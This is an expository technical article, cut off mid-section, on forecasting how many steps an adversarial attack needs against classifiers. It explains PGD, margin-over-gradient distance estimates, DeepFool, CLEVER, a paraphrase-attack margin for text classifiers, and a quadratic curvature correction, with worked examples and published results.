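# Predicting how hard an input is to attack from the local geometry of the model

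## What attack difficulty is and how it is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels, which looks the same to a person but makes the model give it a different label. Two research groups independently found in 2013 that an attacker can compute such patterns by following the model's gradients (NIST, 2025). Researchers have since attacked speech recognisers, malware detectors and text classifiers in the same way.

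Some inputs can be attacked successfully much sooner than others. When Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) attacked a pedestrian detector in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, the detector failed on some street images within a few steps and on others only after more than a hundred. They wanted to know whether they could predict this difference from the clean image alone. The answer depends on what "difficult" means, and researchers use the word for at least three different quantities.

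### The boundary and the size of a change

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. The margin, g(x), is positive while the model's output is correct and zero at the boundary. A common choice is the probability the model gives to the true label minus the highest probability it gives to any other. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2, and if both are 0.5, the input is on the boundary. For a detector, the margin can be the log of its confidence in an object minus the log of the threshold below which it discards the detection.

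An image is a list of numbers, and so is a change to it. A norm measures the size of that change as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Changing just one number by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms. The second change is smaller in ℓ2 but about sixteen times larger in ℓ∞, so a distance to the boundary means little unless the norm is specified.

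Random noise must be very strong to fool most networks. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that for almost any input, the decision boundary is close in a few directions. An attack is a way of finding one of those directions.

### How an iterative attack runs

The standard example is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works like this:

1. Start from the clean input, sometimes with a little random noise added.
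2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, this gives the direction of change that makes the model's error grow.
3. Take a short step that way. In the ℓ∞ version every pixel moves up or down by the same amount α; in the ℓ2 version the whole image moves a length α along the gradient.
4. If the result is now further from the clean input than a fixed limit ε, pull it back to the edge of the limit. This is the projection.
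5. Check the model's answer, then stop or go back to step 2.

The ℓ∞ step is x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ℓ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)), where ℓ is the loss, y the true label and Π the projection. Settings vary widely. Work on small images often uses ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, while Xu and colleagues used up to 500 steps of 0.005 with an ℓ2 limit of 2.0. The number of steps an attack needs depends heavily on these choices. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the rule of thumb that this number grows with the distortion allowed and shrinks as the step size grows.

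Measured difficulty also depends on when the attacker checks for success. An input that fools the model at one step can be classified correctly again after more steps, as *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) documents. The effort an attack takes is therefore counted only up to its first success.

PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. Query-based attackers see only the model's outputs. Score-based attackers receive confidence values, from which they can estimate a gradient, while decision-based attackers receive only the final label. NIST reports that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids these queries by building a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and submitting the result to the target. Nearly all the work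 happens on the substitute, so the number of queries to the target reflects very little of it.

### Distance, success and cost

Boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that reaches the decision boundary. It depends on the model, the input and the norm, but not on the attack algorithm. It can rarely be computed exactly for large networks. Attacks that search for the smallest change return one that works but may not be the smallest, so its size is an upper bound on the distance, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

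Success within a fixed limit is a binary measure of whether the attack makes the model misclassify the input without exceeding ε. The share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack is its robust accuracy, which most comparisons of defences report.

Attack cost is the computation or time that one attack algorithm uses before it first succeeds. Scionis and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the model. In *Attack as Defense* (2021), Zhao, Yang and colleagues used attack cost to detect inputs that had already been tampered with. They rejected seconds as a measure because timings vary too much with the load on the computer, and counted iterations instead. They also ruled out the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step on every input and so can't distinguish inputs by attack cost. *AttackBench* (2024) records distance and attack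 cost separately for every input, which is the safe practice.

An input closer to the decision boundary can take more steps to attack, as a constructed example shows. Suppose an ℓ2 PGD attack takes steps of 0.1 and can move an input at most 0.5 from where it started. Input u is 0.28 from the boundary, and input v is 0.38 from it. At v, the gradient points straight at the nearest part of the boundary, so the attack crosses in four steps. At u, the gradient initially points elsewhere, so the attack moves out to the 0.5 limit, slides along the edge of the allowed region, and crosses on the twelfth step.

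| Measure | u | v | Harder input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | 0.28 | 0.38 | v |
| Adversarial example exists within 0.3 | yes | no | v |
| Adversarial example exists within 0.5 | yes | yes | tie |
| PGD steps to first success | 12 | 4 | u |
| PGD succeeds within 10 steps | no | yes | u |

Such detours happen on real networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) compares the changes found by iterative attacks with the smallest changes that would succeed. On a network trained to resist attack, the true minimum for images of the digit 9 was 21% to 47% better than what the attack had found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the true minimum.

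### Difficulty as an average over attacks

Xu and colleagues define difficulty through cost. Write C(x, A; f) for the cost that attack A incurs on input x against model f, in iterations, seconds or queries. The difficulty of x is then the expected cost over a distribution P of attacks:

K(x; f) = E[C(x, A; f)], with A drawn from P.

The definition does not specify P, and an input's difficulty depends on the choice of P. The same image can have different difficulties under a family of gradient attacks and a family of label-only attacks, and both values would be correct.

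Attacks with large counts also dominate the average. Suppose input w takes 5 PGD steps and 2,000 queries of a decision-based attack, and input z takes 50 steps and 1,000 queries. With equal weights the averages are 1,002.5 and 525, so w ranks as harder, although PGD needed only a tenth as many steps on it. The geometric mean, which amounts to averaging logarithms, reverses the order, with 100 for w and 224 for z. Adding steps to queries is dubious anyway, and a common unit such as model passes would help with that, but one attack with large counts could still decide the ranking. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting no average and comparing their forecast with each attack's step count separately.

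For asking whether one forecast can serve several attacks, it is more useful to split the logarithm of the cost into parts:

log C(x, A) = m + a(x) + b(A) + c(x, A).

Here m is the overall mean, and a(x) is the effect of the input, meaning how much harder than average it is under every attack. b(A) is the effect of the attack, since some algorithms are slow on every input. c(x, A) is the remaining interaction, the extra difficulty of this input for this attack. If w had needed 100 queries and z 1,000, the decision-based attack's count would have been twenty times PGD's on both inputs, with no interaction. With 2,000 queries for w and 1,000 for z, the interaction is large enough to reverse which input is harder.

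A difficulty score computed from the clean input, before anyone has chosen an attack, is a single number per input, so it can track the input effect a(x) but not the interaction c(x, A) for two attacks that disagree. Such a score predicts difficulty across attacks only if the input effect is large compared with the interaction, and their relative size depends on the family of attacks. PGD and its close variants follow similar gradients, so agreement between them may be weak evidence of how hard the same inputs are for an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

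Two results suggest some interaction between input and attack. Scionis and colleagues combine attacks into ensembles because no single attack finds the smallest change on every input. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) measures difficulty differently, as an input's average loss over the course of training, and finds clearly different values for clean, FGSM and PGD inputs. Neither result directly concerns the effort an attack takes or rules out a large effect of the input itself.

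### Comparing a forecast with the outcome

The usual test of a difficulty score is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares each input's rank by score with its rank by the number of steps the attack needs. With n inputs, no ties, and d for the difference between an input's two ranks, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Because ρ depends only on order, it doesn't change if an attack is twenty times slower on every input, so the attack effect b(A) doesn't matter, and neither does the choice between steps and log steps. For the same reason, a user might still be unable to tell from a score with a ρ of 1 whether an image needs 20 steps or 2,000.

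If an attack stops at 500 steps with the model still correct, we know only that success would take more than 500 steps. Statisticians call such a value right-censored, and researchers who predict the running time of algorithms have long faced the same problem. According to *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012), most early work in that field recorded a stopped run as if it had finished at the cutoff. *Run2Survive* (2020) explains that this systematically underestimates the true running time, and *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) points out that leaving out stopped runs does too. A common convention in the field is to record ten times the cutoff for a stopped run, which is arbitrary but at least overestimates some runs instead of underestimating them all.

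The penalty assigned to unfinished inputs strongly affects averages but not ranks, because those inputs tie for last place whether the penalty is 500 or 5,000. Leaving them out, however, can change a rank correlation. Suppose a score ranks five inputs from easiest to hardest. The attack takes 2 steps on the first, never succeeds on the second, and takes 9, 60 and 300 steps on the other three. The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the unfinished input is dropped, but 0.4 if it is kept and counted as the hardest. Xu and colleagues plot the images that are still unbroken after 500 steps separately, and do not state whether their correlations include them.

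An unfinished run can also mean two things. The attack may have needed more steps, or no successful attack may exist within the limit, in which case the expected cost defined above is infinite. In medical statistics, the counterpart of the second case is a patient who never relapses, however long the study lasts. *A bivariate cure copula model with zero-inflated gamma frailty for right-censored data* (2026) treats such patients as tied at infinity when computing Spearman's ρ. For runs that were only cut short, *Spearman Rank Correlation Screening for Ultrahigh-dimensional Censored Data* (2017) uses an expected rank, halfway between the rank of the cutoff and the top rank. If every run has the same cutoff, both methods give the inputs the same ranking.

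*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of iterations and checking whether the attack succeeds on more inputs, which is a quick way to help tell the cases apart. If it doesn't, more steps of the same attack probably won't help, though a different attack still might.

### Step counts in adversarial training

Researchers treated the number of steps an attack takes as a measure of something about the input before they tried to predict that number. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) suggests the number of iterations as an indicator of how hard an attack is. Developers later used this idea in adversarial training, where they train a model on adversarial examples generated during training.

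Standard adversarial training runs PGD for a fixed number of steps on every image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that continuing after an image has crossed the decision boundary pushes it deep into another class's region, and the model then struggles to fit both the image and that class. Their "friendly" version stops PGD as soon as the model misclassifies the image, or a chosen number of steps later. Easy images therefore get fewer steps than hard ones, which also saves computation.

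Later that year Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, put the count itself to use. They took k, the least number of PGD steps that breaks an image, as a stand-in for boundary distance (more exactly, k times the step size) and gave fragile images more weight in training. One of their formulas is

weight = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2k/K))) / 2,

where K is the maximum number of steps and λ shifts the curve. With λ at 0 and K at 10, an image that breaks after 3 steps gets a weight of 0.98, one that breaks after 7 gets 0.02, and one that survives all ten gets practically nothing. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 46.7% to 53.8% at the end of training.

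That entire gain disappeared under a slightly different attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the model's raw output scores by ten before computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The model with standard training never dropped below 46% in their tests. They attributed the drop to subtle gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the model's gradients had become a poor guide to finding them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had conceded that their method works better against some attacks than others.

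Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticized the step count as a measure of difficulty. With a cap of ten, it can take only a handful of values, and the top value is ambiguous. The published algorithm checks the model's answer before each step but not after the last one, so an image that breaks on step ten gets the same count as an image that never breaks. The count also depends on the path the attack takes. On one image, PGD stalled at about the 14th step and had still not succeeded after 50, while a version with momentum and an adaptive step size succeeded on step 15. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, repeat the objection.

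These are good objections to the step count as a measure of distance, but they are weaker against it as a measure of how much computation an attack needs. Plain PGD ran 50 steps on that image and failed, which matters to anyone predicting how much computation PGD will use. In the terms used above, the gap between 50 and 15 is mostly interaction. The example is also a single image chosen to make the point, so it doesn't show how often two attacks disagree this much.

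Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the count with the margin, which is the true label's probability minus the runner-up's and varies continuously. Computing the margin on the clean image requires no attack, so it is also a simple difficulty score. Holtz and colleagues doubted that the margin is enough. They argued that even close to the boundary, a difference in probabilities need not match the true distance, and in their experiments many attacked images ended up in a class other than the one with the smallest margin.

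## Estimating the distance from the margin and the gradient

The margin is in units of the model's output, while the attacker changes the input, so the margin can't serve as a distance on its own. The simplest correction is to divide it by the slope, which is how much the margin falls for each unit of change to the input. An image with a margin of 0.6 and a slope of 3 is about 0.2 from the boundary, while one with a margin of 0.2 and a slope of 0.5 is about 0.4 from it. The first image has three times the margin but is only half as far away, so Holtz and colleagues had reason to doubt the margin as a measure of distance.

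### When the margin is linear

Suppose the margin is linear around the input x. Then a change δ to the input gives

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

where ∇g(x) is the gradient, which lists the slope for every pixel, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The attacker needs the smallest δ that brings this to zero.

Take the ℓ2 norm first. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, ∇g(x) · δ can't be larger in absolute value than ‖∇g(x)‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂. To remove a margin of g(x), the change must therefore have a length of at least g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂, and a change that runs straight down the gradient needs exactly that much. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can move every pixel by the same amount t at no extra cost. Each pixel then lowers the margin by t times the absolute value of its own slope, so the total drop is t times the sum of those values, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The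 two distances are

ℓ2 distance = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂

ℓ∞ distance = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₁.

Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The estimate is exact for a linear model and approximate for a neural network. The norm of the gradient is the dual of the norm that measures the change to the input. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

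Here is a two-class example with two pixels. Let the margin be g(x) = 0.3x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 0.08 and the input be (0.8, 0.3), so that g(x) = 0.2. The gradient is (0.3, −0.4), with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.7. The ℓ2 distance is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the attacker covers it by moving to (0.56, 0.62), where the margin is zero. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286, and the attacker covers it by lowering the first pixel and raising the second by that amount.

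The choice of norm can change which input looks harder to attack. Imagine two images of 3,072 numbers, both with a margin of 0.2 and a gradient of ℓ2 norm 1. In the first image, the gradient is nonzero for only one number, and in the second it has the same magnitude for every number. The estimated ℓ2 distance is 0.2 for both images. But the ℓ1 norms of the gradients are 1 and 55.4, so the estimated ℓ∞ distances are 0.2 and 0.0036. A forecast for an ℓ∞ attack should therefore use the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

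The estimate also depends on whether the margin is computed from raw scores or probabilities. Multiplying the margin by ten doesn't change the estimate, since the gradient also grows tenfold, but converting raw scores into probabilities does, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Take a two-class model in which the raw score of the true label leads by z, and suppose this lead is linear in the input and falls by 1 per unit of change. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.6, the true distance is 0.41 and the probability margin gives an estimate of 0.42. At a probability of 0.99, the true distance is 4.6 and the estimate is 49.5. These errors can reverse a ranking of inputs because they grow with the model's confidence, which is a good reason to compute the estimate from raw scores.

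With more than two classes, each rival label has its own boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compute the ratio for every rival and take the smallest. Write f_k for the raw score of class k and c for the class the model currently outputs. For the ℓ2 norm the estimate is

min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖₂.

In a linear classifier, the inputs with label c form a region with flat sides, and the formula gives the distance to the nearest side. The nearest side may not be the boundary with the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 1.0 with a slope of 2, its boundary is 0.5 away, while the boundary of a class that trails by 1.5 with a slope of 5 is 0.3 away. This fits the observation by Holtz and colleagues that attacked images often end up in a class other than the one with the smallest margin. Checking every class takes more computation,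 since a model with 1,000 classes needs a gradient for each.

### DeepFool repeats the estimate

Neural networks aren't linear, so a change of the estimated length may stop short of the boundary or go past it. DeepFool is an attack that deals with this by estimating again from wherever it lands:

1. Compute the raw scores and their gradients at the current point.
2. Find the rival with the smallest estimated distance, and make exactly the change that would reach its boundary if the scores were linear.
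3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The sequence can settle on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 at the end. For two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The length of its first step is the first-order estimate at the clean image, so computing that length gives a forecast without changing the image.

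A one-dimensional example shows what DeepFool's later steps correct. Suppose the margin after travelling a distance t is g(t) = 1 − t + 0.2t². The margin initially falls at a rate of 1, so the first step has length 1. The slope flattens along the way, which leaves a margin of 0.2. The next two steps add 0.33 and 0.05, bringing the total to 1.38, almost exactly the distance to the boundary. The first step, which is the forecast from the clean input, was 28% too short. If the margin is instead g(t) = 1 − 0.5t − 0.125t², the slope steepens, and the first step has length 2 and lands beyond the boundary, which is at 1.46. DeepFool stops there because the label has changed, so its forecast and final answer are both 37% too long.

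On real image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports that it usually needs fewer than four on modern networks. So few iterations suggest that the margin is close to linear over the short distance to the boundary, which is encouraging for the forecast, but they don't show how close to linear it is. In the first constructed example, three steps also get within a tenth of a percent of the boundary, even though the forecast was off by more than a quarter.

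DeepFool's repeated linear estimates can also find changes that are, on average, at least as small as those found by a much slower general-purpose optimiser. On one CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 norm of DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's norm. An earlier optimisation method averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method averaged 12%, with a step just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

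DeepFool typically changes an image more than it needs to. The smallest successful change would stop working if the attacker shrank it at all, but when Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled down DeepFool's changes on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of full size. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, and many of DeepFool's changes did not, so their direction was also slightly wrong. Each step follows the gradient at the current point, and nothing ensures that the steps add up to the shortest route from the original image.

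After DeepFool crosses the boundary, the attack by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues computes the gradient there and keeps only the part of the total change that lies along this gradient. If the label has changed back, it repeats the whole process. This reduced the median ℓ2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10 but increased the number of gradients computed from 14 to 32. They also prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one, if the boundary is close enough and the gradient never gets too small or changes too quickly.

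A 50% excess would not change the ranking of inputs if it were the same for every image. Errors that differ between images can change the ranking, and the first-order estimate can be either too high or too low.

### CLEVER: a lower bound from the steepest gradient nearby

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the slope at the clean input with the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around it, aiming for an estimate that errs in only one direction. They called their score CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

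The argument is short. Let L be the largest value of the gradient's dual norm inside a ball of radius R around x. Within the ball, the margin can't fall by more than L for each unit of distance, so

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is below g(x)/L, so no adversarial example can be closer than that. L holds only inside the ball of radius R, so the bound is the smaller of g(x)/L and R. If the attack may end in any class, the bound is the minimum over the rival classes. Weng and colleagues prove this for smooth models and extend it to ReLU networks, whose output has kinks where the ordinary gradient doesn't exist.

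Because the ball includes x itself, L is at least as large as the gradient norm at x, so the bound cannot exceed the first-order estimate. In the DeepFool example, where the margin steepens, the slope reaches 1 at a distance of 2. A ball of radius 2 therefore gives a bound of 1, compared with a true distance of 1.46 and a first-order estimate of 2. With a radius of 5, the steepest slope is 1.75 and the bound drops to 0.57. A large ball gives a valid but needlessly low bound because it includes slopes that an attacker would never meet on the way to the boundary.

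The maximum gradient norm, L, is hard to compute. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Sampling gradients at random points and keeping the largest norm is easy, but usually underestimates L. If L is too small, the estimated distance is too large and is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

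Weng and colleagues try to close this gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the maxima of larger and larger batches settle into a stable distribution after rescaling, it must belong to one of three families. A gradient norm with a finite upper limit points to the reverse Weibull family, in which the probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

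Here a is the endpoint that no maximum can exceed, b sets the spread, and c sets the shape. Fitting this curve to many batch maxima gives an estimate of a, which is used in place of L even if no sampled gradient was that steep.

For one input and one target class, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set the margin to the score of the predicted class minus the score of the target class.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient norm of the margin at each, and keep the largest.
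3. Repeat step 2 until there are 500 batch maxima.
4. Fit the reverse Weibull distribution to them by maximum likelihood and read off the endpoint a.
5. Return g(x)/a or R, whichever is smaller.

With 500 batches, CLEVER computes 512,000 gradients for each target class, and nine times as many on a ten-class problem with no fixed target. On a graphics card of the time, one batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, so 500 batches would take about 42 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough. But even 50 batches require about 51,000 gradients, while the attack they used for comparison ran for 1,000 iterations on the same network, so CLEVER makes little sense as a way to save computation on a single attack.

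A standard goodness-of-fit test supported the choice of distribution, failing to reject the reverse Weibull at the 5% level for at least 93% of the images on every network. But a distribution can fit the gradients at randomly sampled points well even if the samples missed a small region where the margin is much steeper, and attackers search for such regions.

Random sampling can badly underestimate L. An older method estimates L by dividing the difference in margin between pairs of random points by the distance between them. In thousands of dimensions, the line between two random points is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the measured slopes are far too small. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with a random target class, the method gave an average distance of 2.5, while an attack succeeded at 0.37. CLEVER, which uses the full gradient at each point, gave 0.15.

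### CLEVER scores against the Carlini-Wagner attack

Weng and colleagues compared their CLEVER scores with the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty that applies until the model misclassifies the image. An attack has to reach the decision boundary to succeed, so a CLEVER score larger than the attack's distance can't be a lower bound on that image's distance from the boundary.

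The attack had three kinds of target: the class the model considered least likely, a random class, and the runner-up, which is usually the easiest. On ImageNet photographs with least-likely targets, the ℓ2 score exceeded the attack's distance for 4% of images on ResNet-50 and 25% on Inception-v3. With runner-up targets, it did so for 1% and 15%. The ℓ∞ score never exceeded the attack's distance on any of the three ImageNet networks, but the scores were so low that this test was easy to pass. On ResNet-50 with least-likely targets, the average ℓ∞ score was 0.002, while the smaller of two attacks' average distances was 0.015.

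In five of the 33 combinations of 11 networks and three kinds of target, all on small networks, the average ℓ2 CLEVER score exceeded the average distance of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The theorem still holds in these cases, but the estimate of L was too low. Weng and colleagues describe CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound, so it can't serve as a guarantee.

For ranking, a broken bound matters less than whether the ratio of score to distance stays constant. The averages for two of the networks, MobileNet on ImageNet and a simple fully connected network on CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-MLP), look very different in this respect:

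| Network | Target class | Attack's ℓ2 distance | CLEVER score | Score / distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | least likely | 0.837 | 0.617 | 0.74 |
| MobileNet | random | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.73 |
| MobileNet | runner-up | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-MLP | least likely | 1.123 | 0.620 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-MLP | random | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-MLP | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 | 2.29 |

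On MobileNet, the score falls at about the same rate as the distance. On CIFAR-MLP, the score hardly changes while the distance drops to less than a quarter of its value, so the score is nearly useless for telling which kind of target is easier. The bound failed more often on Inception-v3 than on the other ImageNet networks, but the ratios for Inception-v3 lie between 0.78 and 0.83, which makes it one of the better cases for ranking by this measure.

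Without a fixed target, the CIFAR-MLP score averaged 0.219 on 100 images, close to the attack's 0.253. This score is the minimum over nine rival classes, and it is far below the 0.599 average for the runner-up alone. Unless these 100 images were unusual, a class other than the runner-up must often have had the lowest score. For the attack, however, targeting the runner-up was almost as easy as having no fixed target. The score may therefore be about right on the overall distance but wrong about which class is nearest.

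Part of the problem may be that CLEVER samples gradients too far from the image. Weng and colleagues drew points uniformly from a ball of radius 5. In 3,072 dimensions, less than a trillionth of a ball's volume lies within 99% of the radius from its center, so nearly every gradient came from a point about 5 away from the image, but the attack on CIFAR-MLP crossed the boundary at 0.262. Slopes that far out may have little to do with the slope along the attacker's path. This can't be the whole explanation, because the radius was the same for the ImageNet networks, where the scores tracked the distances much better.

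The table gives averages for each kind of target, but a forecast of attack difficulty has to rank individual images. Weng and colleagues plot scores and distances for individual ImageNet images but do not report a rank correlation. In their results, CLEVER scores reflect large differences in distance on some networks but not on others. Later, a second-order version of CLEVER also took curvature into account, and Ian Goodfellow objected that gradient masking can inflate the score.

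### The same ratio for paraphrase attacks

Text can't be shifted by small amounts as pixels can, but an attacker can fool a text classifier by rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning but gets a different label. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, June 2026) showed that margin divided by gradient norm has a close counterpart for these attacks.

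The setting has two models, each of which turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The target model is the classifier under attack, and it makes its decision by applying a linear formula, the readout, to its own embedding of the sentence. The proxy model is used to compare the meanings of sentences. The attacker may use any paraphrase whose proxy embedding is within a distance η of the original's, so η replaces the perturbation limit ε.

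To use derivatives, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari approximate the paraphrases near a sentence by a continuous vector u, each entry of which is an amount of movement in one paraphrase direction. Let J_M and J_P be the matrices that convert a small u into movements of the target and proxy embeddings, and let w be the readout's weights, scaled to length 1. The margin then changes at the rate a = J_Mᵀw, which is its gradient with respect to u. The size of a paraphrase is the distance that the proxy embedding moves, √(uᵀBu), where B = J_PᵀJ_P. The dual of this norm, applied to the gradient, is √(aᵀB⁻¹a). The smallest budget that flips the label in the linear model is therefore

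Z(x) = g(x) / √Σ(x), where Σ(x) = aᵀB⁻¹a.

They call Z the attackability-adjusted margin. If B is the identity matrix, it reduces to the ℓ2 estimate.

Suppose one unit of a first paraphrase direction lowers the margin by 0.3 and moves the proxy embedding by 1, while one unit of a second lowers the margin by 0.1 and moves the proxy embedding by 0.2. If the two proxy movements are at right angles, Σ is 0.3² + (0.1/0.2)² = 0.34, and a margin of 0.2 gives Z = 0.34. The second direction contributes more to Σ, even though it lowers the margin less per unit, because the attacker can move five times as far along it within the same budget.

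Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this flip condition is exact when both embeddings are linear in u. For curved embeddings they add an error term r. Over the same set of small movements, a flip exists if η√Σ is larger than g(x) + r and doesn't exist if η√Σ is smaller than g(x) − r. The error r scales with the square of the budget and grows if the proxy is insensitive to some direction. These results apply to the continuous approximation, and there may be no sentence the attacker can write at the point where it predicts a flip.

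They also prove a more cautious bound that ignores the readout. It replaces Σ with λ*, the largest squared movement of the target embedding in any direction per unit of squared budget. λ* is never smaller than Σ, so the resulting distance is never larger than Z. As with CLEVER, using the worst case makes the estimate safer but less informative. On real sentences, λ* was typically about 30 or 110 times as large as Σ, depending on how they constructed the paraphrase directions, so after taking the square root, the cautious distance is roughly a fifth or a tenth of Z.

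The experiments used FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with Sentence-BERT as the proxy. For each of 185 sentences that FinBERT classified correctly, they generated up to 40 paraphrases and recorded the smallest proxy distance at which one changed the label. Among the 184 sentences with at least one such paraphrase, the rank correlation between Z and this distance was 0.58. For predicting whether a flip existed within a typical budget, Z had an AUC of 0.91. This means that if one picks at random a sentence that flips within the budget and one that doesn't, there is a 91% chance that Z is lower for the one that flips.

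The values of Z were much too low, and every real flip needed a larger budget. At the largest budgets, the linear model predicted flips for 97% of the sentences, but a search through all the retained paraphrases found them for only 39%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute the gap to two causes. A few dozen paraphrases cover very little of the space of possible rewrites, and the target embedding moves less than the linear model predicts once the changes become large. In a separate test with continuous mixtures of words, the linear prediction was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03, but no real paraphrase was closer than about 0.25. These figures come from different constructions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that real paraphrases lie well outside the range where a linear estimate is accurate. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend using Z only for ranking.

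A correlation of 0.58 under these conditions is good evidence that the ratio carries information about distance. It is weaker evidence that the ratio can forecast how hard an input is to attack, because in this experiment they computed J_M and J_P from the embeddings of the generated paraphrases. Computing Z therefore required running FinBERT on every candidate the attacker would try, and checking the labels would have given the answer directly. The version with mixtures of words needs only the original sentence, but they did not test its ranking against real flips. They also do not report a correlation for the margin alone, so we don't know how much dividing by √Σ improved the ranking.

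## Correcting the estimate for curvature

The first-order estimate assumes that the margin keeps falling at the same rate as at the clean input. In the DeepFool examples, the estimate was therefore too short where the slope flattened and too long where it steepened. A second-order estimate also accounts for how quickly the slope is changing. Xu and colleagues use such an estimate, which they call Quad-CLEVER, as their difficulty score.

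### A quadratic model along one line

Let g be the margin at the clean input x, and b the ℓ2 norm of its gradient there. The direction of steepest descent, u, is minus the gradient divided by b. If the attacker moves a distance r in this direction, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

g(x + ru) ≈ g − br + κr²/2, where κ = uᵀHu.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the margin's second derivatives with respect to every pair of input values. The slope flattens along the way if the directional curvature κ is positive and steepens if it is negative.

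Setting the right-hand side to zero gives a quadratic equation. The attacker reaches its smallest positive root first, which is (b − √(b² − 2κg)) / κ. Multiplying the top and bottom by b + √(b² − 2κg) turns this into

Quad-CLEVER = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg)).

The second version doesn't divide by κ, so it still works when κ is zero, where it equals the first-order estimate g/b. The margins in the DeepFool examples were quadratic, so the formula gives their exact distances, 1.38 and 1.46.

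The table shows how the estimate changes with κ for an input with g = 1 and b = 2.

| κ | b² − 2κg | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 44 | 0.23 |
| −2 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −2 | no root |

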